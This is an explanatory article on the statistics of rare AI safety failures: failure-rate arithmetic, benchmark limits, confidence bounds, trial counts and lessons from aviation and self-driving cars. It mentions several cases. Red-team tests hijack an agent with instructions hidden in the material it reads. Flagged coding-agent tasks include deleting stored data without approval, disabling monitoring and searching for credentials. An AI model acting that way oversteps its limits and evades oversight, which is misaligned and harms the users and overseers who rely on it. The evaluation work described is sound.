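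The formula also helps interpret published scores that use an unfamiliar unit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on two of its models, includes a test in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm. In that test, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy and 9.9% did not. If each conversation had ten replies and the noncompliant ones were scattered at random, about 65% of conversations (1 − 0.901^10) would contain at least one. If the noncompliant replies were concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be as low as 9.9%.

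Security tests often directly report the chance of at least one failure. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in the material it read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate of a single attempt on Astra could be from about 0.6%, if all the attacks were equally likely to succeed, to 8.5%, if a few always worked and the rest never did.

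Failures are often not independent. When someone publishes a working attack, thousands of people may try it on the same day. The expected number of failures is still n × p, where p is the average rate, but the failures come in bursts, so more days have none and more have very many. For a large service, the expected number is also more informative than the chance of at least one failure. At a billion messages a day, that chance is nearly 100% whether the rate is one in a million or one in 100 million, but the expected number is 1,000 at the first rate and 10 at the second.

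### Splitting a rate into factors

Most messages to a chatbot give it no opportunity to fail a person in crisis. It is therefore useful to split the rate:

rate of harm = rate of the dangerous situation × failure rate within it × chance that a failure leads to harm

Engineers have long estimated the probability of each sequence of events that could damage a nuclear plant's reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar analysis of the paths from an AI system to harm in society. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also treats severe misuse as a chain in which an attacker must complete every step. The probability of each step has to be conditional on the steps before it, so the relevant failure rate is the one among people in crisis, which may differ from the rate in other conversations.

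OpenAI's figures from October 2025 supply part of this calculation for ChatGPT. The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which makes about 1.2 million people a week. (The figure of 0.05% of messages quoted earlier has a different unit and a broader definition.)

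The second factor is harder to find. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for its predecessor. The test was deliberately difficult, so the 9% failure rate is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI also estimated that failures in this area had fallen by 65% in real use, but it didn't give the starting rate, which means the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

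None of these figures helps with the third factor. A reply can fall short of the standard in minor ways, and most such replies presumably do not contribute to a death. People in crisis are also at higher risk whatever a chatbot tells them, so an evaluator can't estimate this factor just by counting the deaths that follow bad replies. The table uses a purely illustrative assumption that one failure in 1,000 leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, and it counts at most one failure per person per week.

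| Failure rate among users in crisis | Failures per week | Serious harms per week |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 108,000 | 108 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 1.2 |

The second factor alone makes these results vary 90-fold, and the third is even less certain. The calculation is still useful because it identifies two missing measurements, the failure rate in typical crisis conversations and how often a failure does harm.

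### Testing only the dangerous situations

Factoring can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the true failure rate among users in crisis is 1%. Only 0.15% of user-weeks involve a crisis, so an evaluator who samples from all users would need about 667,000 user-weeks to expect ten failures, while one who samples only users in crisis would need 1,000.

The evaluator must multiply the result by 0.15% to convert it into a rate for the whole service, so any error in that share causes the same proportional error in the rate. If the true share were 0.05%, a detector that caught every real case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users would flag about 0.15% of all users, three times the true share. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

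The method also misses failures in situations that the evaluator did not think of. Suppose the model fails one in 100,000 of the remaining users, perhaps because they are in distress but do not show it explicitly. There are so many remaining users that these failures would make up 40% of the total, and a test limited to explicit crises would find none of them.

Rates from different sources may not be compatible. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. In July 2026 OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give disallowed mental health responses in 0.02% of conversation turns. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an impossible failure rate of 200%. One likely reason is that the second category is wider, since the mental health test described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers isolated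 delusions as well as psychosis and mania. Some of the flagged responses may also be false alarms, because OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels can be imprecise for rare behaviour.

### Setting a tolerable rate

A tolerable rate comes from running the calculation backwards, starting from the number of harms that the developer or regulator would accept over the whole deployment:

tolerable failure rate = tolerable harms / (number of dangerous situations × chance that a failure leads to harm)

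With 1.2 million people in crisis each week, there are about 62 million dangerous user-weeks a year. If the limit were ten serious harms a year and one failure in 1,000 led to such harm, the tolerable failure rate would be about 1 in 6,200 dangerous user-weeks. If one failure in 100 led to harm, it would be 1 in 62,000. Setting the limit requires a judgement about how much harm the benefits of the service can justify.

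The same rate becomes less tolerable as a service grows. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the share in crisis were still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week, and the failure rate would have to fall by a ninth just to keep the number of harms constant.

For some failures, even one occurrence is unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. An evaluator cannot show that a failure rate is exactly zero, but can set a limit on the chance of one or more failures across all uses. When that limit is small, dividing it by the number of uses gives the tolerable failure rate. For example, keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over 365 billion messages requires a rate below about 1 in 37 trillion, which is far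 too low for anyone to check by running the model and counting failures.

A tolerable rate depends as much on severity as on exposure. OpenAI forecast that 0.07% of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns would contain disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% for the previous model, and accepted the increase partly because the rate was low. At a billion turns a day, the increase would add 200,000 such replies daily, before any filtering. In the coding test, 0.063% of Astra's tasks were flagged at severity 3 or above, a level that includes deleting stored data without approval and disabling monitoring systems. This rate is close to the forecast for sexual content, but the two kinds of failure warrant different limits.

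When data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. An evaluator can then set a separate limit for each severity band without claiming to know the rate precisely.

### Common mistakes

Evaluators often count something easier to measure than the failure they care about, such as refusals in AI evaluation or self-harm in suicide research. Both are common, easy to recognise and only loosely tied to the outcome that matters. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on a measure that counts refusals, but a blunt refusal can be a failure when the user is in crisis. Under OpenAI's standard, the model should respond with care and guide the person towards real-world support. OpenAI reported Astra's refusals of harmless requests as well as its handling of harmful ones.

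A test score can also change without any visible change in real use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the simulated self-harm conversations, a statistically significant drop from the 96.7% of the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model on real users. The simulated users may have differed from real ones, or the live trial may not have been sensitive enough to detect the difference.

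Another mistake is to change the definition after seeing the results. Suppose a test produces 20 failures in 10,000 conversations, and the evaluator rereads them and decides that 12 were not serious enough to count. The measured failure rate falls by 60%, although the model has not changed. Because the evaluator reread only the failures, the revision could only lower the rate.

Developers have good reasons to revise definitions. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment because they overlapped, and by September it tracked 11 kinds of agent misbehaviour, up from 6. Such changes don't distort a comparison between an old and a new model if the evaluator applies the new definition to both, as OpenAI did when it ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same coding tasks.

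The results of that comparison also show why severities need separate counts.

| Share of tasks flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | −30% |
| Severity 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) | −53% |

Astra improved at both levels, but a combined count would barely reflect the severe failures, which make up 34 of its roughly 7,400 flags. If severe failures had doubled from Sol's 73 to 146, the combined rate would still have fallen from 19.6% to 13.9%. A total can also miss changes in the type of failure. Flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent with Astra even though the total number of flags fell.

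## What a benchmark average can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. If an acceptable answer earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the headline score is the average mark. This score works well for common errors, but it is a poor measure of rare, severe failures because the test has too few items, its designers chose difficult items instead of typical ones, every failure counts the same, and the model usually answers each item only once.

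### Two models with the same score

Suppose two chatbots each fail one item on a benchmark of 1,000 items typical of their real use, so both score 99.9%. Suppose also that their true failure rates are both 0.1%, and that they differ only in how many of their failures are severe.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Rate of all failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
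| Rate of severe failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the one failed item is severe | 0.1% | 10% |
| Minor failures in 10 million replies | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Severe failures in 10 million replies | 10 | 1,000 |

Model B fails severely a hundred times as often as Model A, but its one failure on the benchmark would be minor nine times out of ten. If that failure were severe, the score would still be 99.9%.

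With so few items, the score is also a poor guide to the overall failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% has a 9% chance of scoring 99.9% on 1,000 items, and a model with a rate 40 times higher, 0.4%, has a 7% chance.

A bigger test would fix the second problem but not the equal weighting. Safety engineers multiply the likelihood of each kind of failure by its severity and add up the results. If one severe failure were as bad as 1,000 minor ones, 10 million replies from Model A would do about as much harm as 20,000 minor failures, and 10 million from Model B about as much as a million. Model B would then be 50 times as risky, but the two models would have the same pass-fail average on a test of any size.

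Most safety benchmarks do not distinguish severe failures from mild ones. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 166 (79%) used a pass-fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they used.

### Difficult prompts and real conversations

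Benchmark designers choose difficult items because easy ones produce few failures to study. The failure rate on a benchmark can therefore differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. They ran Ash and three general-purpose OpenAI models on published sets of safety prompts, collecting 100 answers to each prompt, and then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash.

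Reported failure rates on suicide and self-injury prompts range from 0.4% to 11.27% for Ash and from 29.0% to 54.4% for the general models. These ranges combine two tests that measure different things. In one, a language model judged whether answers to ten prompts were harmful. In the other, it judged whether the chatbot had directly answered 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk.

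| | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, ten prompts | 0.4% | 12.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| Harmful answers after the user adds an innocent-sounding reason | 10.0% | 13.0% | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Direct answers, all 30 questions | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| Direct answers, six riskiest questions | 0.2% | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
| Direct answers, four least risky questions | 5.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

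The range for the general models leaves out both their lowest result, 12.0%, and their highest, 67.7%. A direct answer can also be safe, as it is for one of the least risky questions, how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. More than half of the gap between Ash's 11.3% and GPT-5's 54.4% comes from the nine questions that clinicians rated as low or very low risk. Ash was also more cautious on the five questions in the second-highest risk group, which it never answered directly, while GPT-5 did so 34% of the time. But on the six riskiest questions, the two gave direct answers at nearly the same rate.

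Failures were much rarer in the 20,000 real conversations. A language model judge read each conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve suicide risk or self-injury. Ash's safety classifier, a separate program that displays a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The remaining three, or 0.015% of all the conversations, mentioned self-injury but not suicide and received no crisis response.

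Several things changed at once between the tests and the field:

- **Inputs.** Every test prompt concerned a dangerous topic, while the judge flagged only 4% of the real conversations. If all 456 conversations that the classifier caught involved a real risk, there were 536 known risky conversations, and the three failures make up 0.6% of them. That is nearly 40 times the headline figure.
- **Definition.** The tests counted harmful or direct answers, and the field study counted missing crisis resources. A harmful reply shown with a crisis banner would have passed the field study.
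- **System.** The tests ran Ash's language model alone, while real users also had the protection of the classifier.

The study has no field results for the general models, so it can't show how they would compare with Ash in real use.

Stamatis and colleagues describe their field figure as a lower bound, because the psychologists read only conversations that the judge flagged. If one in 1,000 of the 19,200 unflagged conversations involved self-harm, there would be about 19 more cases, and nobody would know how Ash handled them. The judge is most likely to miss people who express distress indirectly, and Ash may well misunderstand the same people. One user devised a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although Ash recognised them.

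All three failures came from the first 10,000 conversations, from September 2025. For the second 10,000, from December, the psychologists read a conversation only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of its four readings, up from at least one in September. This narrower search may partly explain why they found no failures in December.

Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, so the study had access to conversations that outside researchers rarely see. But the company had an interest in a good result, and its staff helped choose the tests and define failure. The most useful check would be for independent clinicians to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

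### Asking the same question again

A test that asks each question once cannot distinguish a model that always fails the same one item in 1,000 from a model that fails every item once in 1,000 attempts. Both have an expected score of 99.9%. A developer could repair the first model by fixing one problem, but any user of the second could encounter a failure at any time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently 18 models answer simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in total. The five best models answered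 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% under this rule.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families. If its errors had been spread evenly and at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978^16), so the errors must have been concentrated in a few families.

The 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts. People averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the best models' scores. Each family counts for 0.7 percentage points, so the exam is far too small to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000.

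Small error rates add up over the steps of a task just as they do over many messages. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps.

### Finding where the failures cluster

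Rare failures are easier to measure if they cluster and the evaluator can find the clusters. The goal of *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is to distinguish models whose scores are all close to 100%. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or 10 failures in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million at 99.9%. Ordinary random sampling takes about 10 million trials to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size.

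Kim and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. Certain values caused most of the failures. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7.

The method first draws versions at random and notes which values appear in the failures. It then draws those values more often, and repeats this for ten rounds. Some draws always come from the original mix, so the other versions can still be tested. This produces many more failures to study but makes the raw failure rate much too high. The last step corrects for this by giving each failure less weight the more the method oversampled that version.

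Suppose one number appears in 1% of the versions, and the evaluator uses it in half of a 10,000-question test. The model fails 200 of the 5,000 questions with the number and one of the 5,000 without it, so the raw failure rate is about 2%. Questions with the number were 50 times too common, so each of those 200 failures counts as 1/50, making 4 in total. Questions without it should have made up 99% of the test instead of 50%, so the one failure among them counts as 1.98. The corrected total is about 6 failures in 10,000, or 0.06%.

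On one problem, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On an ordinary test of 1,000 versions of that problem, each model would probably get a perfect score (the chances are 78%, 72% and 54%, respectively), even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

The method needed up to 156 times fewer trials than random sampling, but that result was an outlier. The next-best combination of model and problem needed 17 times fewer, and some needed almost as many as random sampling. The models were small, and each answer was the majority vote of several attempts, up to 24. Voting removes occasional errors, including harmful answers that appear only after many repetitions, and leaves systematic errors, which are easier to find. For one model and problem, the method needed 16 times fewer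 trials with 16 votes, but less than 4 times fewer with four. Chatbot users normally see a single answer. It is also unclear how well the method would work on conversations with people in distress, which, unlike maths problems, don't have known solutions or just a few adjustable parts.

### Making safety benchmarks more informative

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations based on their review. The table pairs the most common weaknesses with the recommendations that address them most directly.

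| Weakness | Benchmarks (of 210) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only known risks, with predetermined triggers | 170 (81%) | State what the test leaves out, and search for new failures |
| Relies on a pass-fail rate | 166 (79%) | Combine the rate with how often the situation arises in real use |
| Does not distinguish levels of severity | 174 (83%) | Base severity levels on research, regulation or an established standard |
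| Uses a fixed dataset | 186 (89%) | Record model versions and settings, and revise the test over time |
| Tests single, isolated exchanges | 143 (68%) | Draw test material from real conversations |

They also recommend treating well-known machine-learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, as safety problems. Designers should state whose values define a harm and consult the people it affects.

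A failure rate is multiplied by how often the situation arises, as in the previous section. Yu and colleagues calculate that, after this step, systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed.

They also suggest, less convincingly, treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. This makes sense if the benchmark misses important failures, but a deliberately difficult test can have a much higher failure rate than real use. An evaluator needs to know how the test inputs differ from real ones before deciding whether the failure rate is too high or too low.

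### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are good at finding types of failure, because one clear example is enough to show that a failure is possible. GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to the six riskiest suicide questions 13.7% of the time on average, almost entirely because it answered one of them directly 81% of the time. The results for individual questions give the developer a specific fault to fix, while the average makes it look like a moderate general weakness. Ash also has a specific fault, since an innocent-sounding reason raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 10%. Benchmarks can also uncover failures that nobody anticipated, although Yu and colleagues found only two that did, one of which used a language model to write its tests.

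Benchmarks also reveal regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. Both versions answer the same questions, so a change in the score cannot come from differences between the questions. On the ten self-harm prompts, the share of answers that were harmful rose from 12% with GPT-5 to 44% with GPT-5.1. Ten prompts are too few to show how much worse the newer model was in general, but a rise that large would justify an investigation before release.

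The size of a test limits which regressions it can catch. On 1,000 items, an increase from 10 failures to 30 is unlikely to be due to chance, but an increase in the severe-failure rate from one in a million to one in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed. Easy benchmarks are useful mainly as a basic check. On one set of plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, Ash gave one unsafe answer in 2,000 and the OpenAI models gave none, so the test could not be used to rank them. A future model that failed it, however, would clearly have a serious problem.

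Benchmarks can test rare situations on purpose. A set of 1,000 prompts about self-harm contains more relevant cases than the 20,000 real conversations with Ash, of which the judge flagged 800. Stamatis and colleagues consider benchmarks especially valuable early in development, before any real conversations exist. But a model that detects that a prompt is artificial may behave differently with a real person.

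## How many trials are needed

An evaluator who runs a chatbot through 20,000 conversations and finds no failures cannot conclude that it never fails. If the chatbot failed once in 100,000 conversations on average, a test of this size would still find no failures 82% of the time. That failure rate is below the test's detection floor, a limit that OpenAI also considers in its own tests.

A trial here is one run of the unit the evaluator has chosen, such as a message, a conversation or a user-week. The calculations below assume at first that trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader detects every failure.

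### When no failures occur

As shown earlier, n independent trials with failure rate p all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which makes the bound about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

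After 20,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of 3 billion for one in a billion. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to published safety tests, including those in the first two rows of this table.

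| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 95% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench, Chinese subset) | 0.14% | 81% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 14% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | practically 0% |

The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a tolerable failure rate. One example above had a limit of 1 dangerous user-week in 6,200, which an evaluator could support with about 18,600 user-weeks, none of them dangerous. The limit of 1 in 37 trillion messages would require about 110 trillion messages without a failure.

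A 95% bound means that if the true rate were any higher than the bound, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6, and for 90% it is replaced with 2.3. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, uses 90% confidence and needs about 45 clean runs for a bound of 5%.

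Drug researchers use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. If none of 300 patients had a stroke, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% even if the drug never causes strokes, so 1% is not an estimate of how often the drug causes them.

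### When some failures occur

For a test with failures, the standard method is the exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose the test has k failures in n trials. The upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit p solves

P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + ... + P(k failures) = 0.025

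where P(i failures) = [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i). Spreadsheets and statistical software can do the calculation.

When failures are rare and trials are many, the interval for the expected number of failures depends almost entirely on k. Dividing that interval's limits by n gives the interval for the failure rate. The last column uses a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% above the limit, as the rule of three does.

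| Failures seen | Exact 95% interval for the expected number | Normal approximation | Trials for an upper bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 17 million |
| 96 | 78 to 117 | 77 to 115 | 114 million |

The normal approximation, "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors", fails here for two reasons. It treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, although a count can't fall below zero and can easily rise. It also calculates the standard error from the observed failures, so a test that happens to find too few failures also appears too precise. With no failures, the standard error is zero, and the approximation implies that the model will certainly never fail.

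In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 3 safety failures in 90 cases (3.3%) for one group of models. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 9.4%, while the normal approximation gives −0.4% to 7.0%.

An evaluator should either fix the number of trials in advance or use a method designed for repeated checking. Extending a test after seeing a failure makes a bad model more likely to pass. For example, an evaluator who sees one failure in 3 million trials might continue to 4.7 million and claim the same bound if no more occur. A model that fails on average once per million trials would pass the original test 5% of the time, but 7.6% of the time with this optional extension.

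*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides such a method for a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that the test has not yet revealed. This quantity suits developers who fix each kind of failure as they find it. The evaluator can check the bound after every trial and stop as soon as it is low enough, and the stated confidence still holds. Allowing this usually makes the bound wider than a fixed-size test would give, although on a set of real coding-agent sessions the method did better than a simpler fixed-size bound.

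### Measuring the rate precisely

An upper bound may be enough to approve a release, but forecasting the number of failures requires an estimate of the rate. Its precision depends on how many failures the evaluator sees. A count of k rare, independent failures has a standard deviation of about √k, so the margin of error as a share of the estimate is

1.96 × √k / k = 1.96 / √k

For a margin of plus or minus 20%, k must be (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96.

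| Margin of error | Failures needed | Trials at 1 in 10,000 | Trials at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 150,000 | 15 million |
| ±20% | 96 | 960,000 | 96 million |
| ±10% | 384 | 3.8 million | 384 million |

With 15 failures, the margin is about 50%, though the exact interval is uneven, running from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it. Two failures in 10 million trials give a much wider percentage margin than 100 failures in 10,000 trials.

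### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is worse than the old one. Suppose the worse model fails R times as often as the safer one, and the evaluator runs the same number of trials on each. If the safer model has x failures on average, the expected difference is (R − 1)x, and its standard deviation is about √((R + 1)x). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, the difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for x gives

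x = 7.85 × (R + 1) / (R − 1)²

| Worse model's rate, relative to the safer one | Failures expected in the safer model | Trials per model if the safer one fails once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 432 | 432 million |
| 1.5 times | 78 | 78 million |
| 2 times | 23 to 24 | about 23.5 million |
| 3 times | 8 | 8 million |

Detecting even a twofold difference in failure rate between two models takes about eight times as many trials per model as showing, from a run with no failures, that a model's rate is below the safer model's. Kaur calculates that distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, which again means about 23 failures in the safer model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that difference is only 23%, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

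Small tests can therefore miss large differences. In *PresenceBench*, one set of instructions led to 6 safety failures in 72 cases and another to 1 in 72. This sixfold difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116), but the test was too small to show that the instructions were equally safe. By contrast, in OpenAI's comparison of two coding agents, one had 73 severe flags and the other had 34, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if the flags were independent.

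### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that this number is a target for the safety argument, not a failure rate anyone has measured by testing.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

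The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem, including continuing to fix bugs and extrapolating the falling failure rate. They applied this method to six experimental programs and found that just finding the last bug they needed to fix to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough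 takes as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough.

Suppose a chatbot mishandles one crisis in 1,000, and a separate classifier used as a second safeguard also misses one in 1,000. Both fail in one crisis in a million if their errors are independent, but in one in 1,000 if they fail on the same people, such as those who express distress indirectly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached similar conclusions. They added that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long period of failure-free running afterwards before they can trust the repaired program. Retraining a language model to remove one failure can also change its behaviour elsewhere, so failure-free trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

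Testing self-driving cars poses the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to be driven to compare their safety with that of American drivers, whose crashes caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013.

| Goal (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
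| Measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance given for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last. The distances for injuries are about 70 times shorter because injuries are about 70 times more common. As with suicide attempts and deaths, the more common outcome is easier to study but may not have the same causes as the rarer one.

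Language models are easier to test than cars or flight software because an evaluator can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could work for systems that receive few inputs and can process them much faster in a test than in use. If running and grading a short conversation cost one cent, 3 million conversations would cost $30,000. But 3 billion conversations would cost $30 million, and an agent task that takes hours costs far more than a cent. When failures are rare enough, the evaluator needs methods that require fewer samples.

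### What prior knowledge adds

A bound based only on the test leaves out everything else the evaluator knows, such as how earlier models behaved. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. The evaluator can then say, for example, that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which the ordinary bound cannot establish.

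One convenient family of priors represents earlier knowledge as b clean trials. After n more clean trials, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)), or about 3/(b + n). The table shows how 20,000 clean trials affect the bounds of three evaluators with different priors.

| Prior knowledge (b) | Bound before the test | Bound after 20,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every rate equally plausible) | 950,000 per million | 150 per million |
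| 10,000 | 300 per million | 100 per million |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 per million | 2.9 per million |

The evaluator with no strong opinion gets the bound given by the rule of three. The most confident evaluator gets a bound 50 times lower, but that bound comes almost entirely from the prior rather than the test.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach but find that even it can't show software to be very reliable from testing alone. If an engineer starts with no prior knowledge and a program runs for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, the engineer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours. A thousand hours of testing can support a median time to failure of a million hours only if the engineer believed roughly that figure before testing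 began.

The evidence for such a strong belief is usually lacking. Suppose a developer's last ten models all met a safety target. If we considered all success rates equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next model will meet the target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, and even this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. An 8% chance of missing the target is far too high when the target is one failure in a million. Prior knowledge can also count against a model, as when its predecessor failed often.

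Kaur uses a simpler version with only two possible failure rates. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. When failures are rarer, a test of the same size with no failures should shift these probabilities less, so the conclusion depends more on the prior.

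Bayesian analysis is most useful when the prior comes from relevant data and the evaluator shows how the result changes under other reasonable priors. If a release looks safe under one prior and unsafe under another, the test results are not enough to determine whether it is safe.

### When trials are not independent

All of these calculations count each trial as a separate piece of evidence. Many test sets consist of variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

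design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of trials = n / design effect

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster of related trials, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Every trial counts in full if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all trials in a cluster have the same result and count as one.

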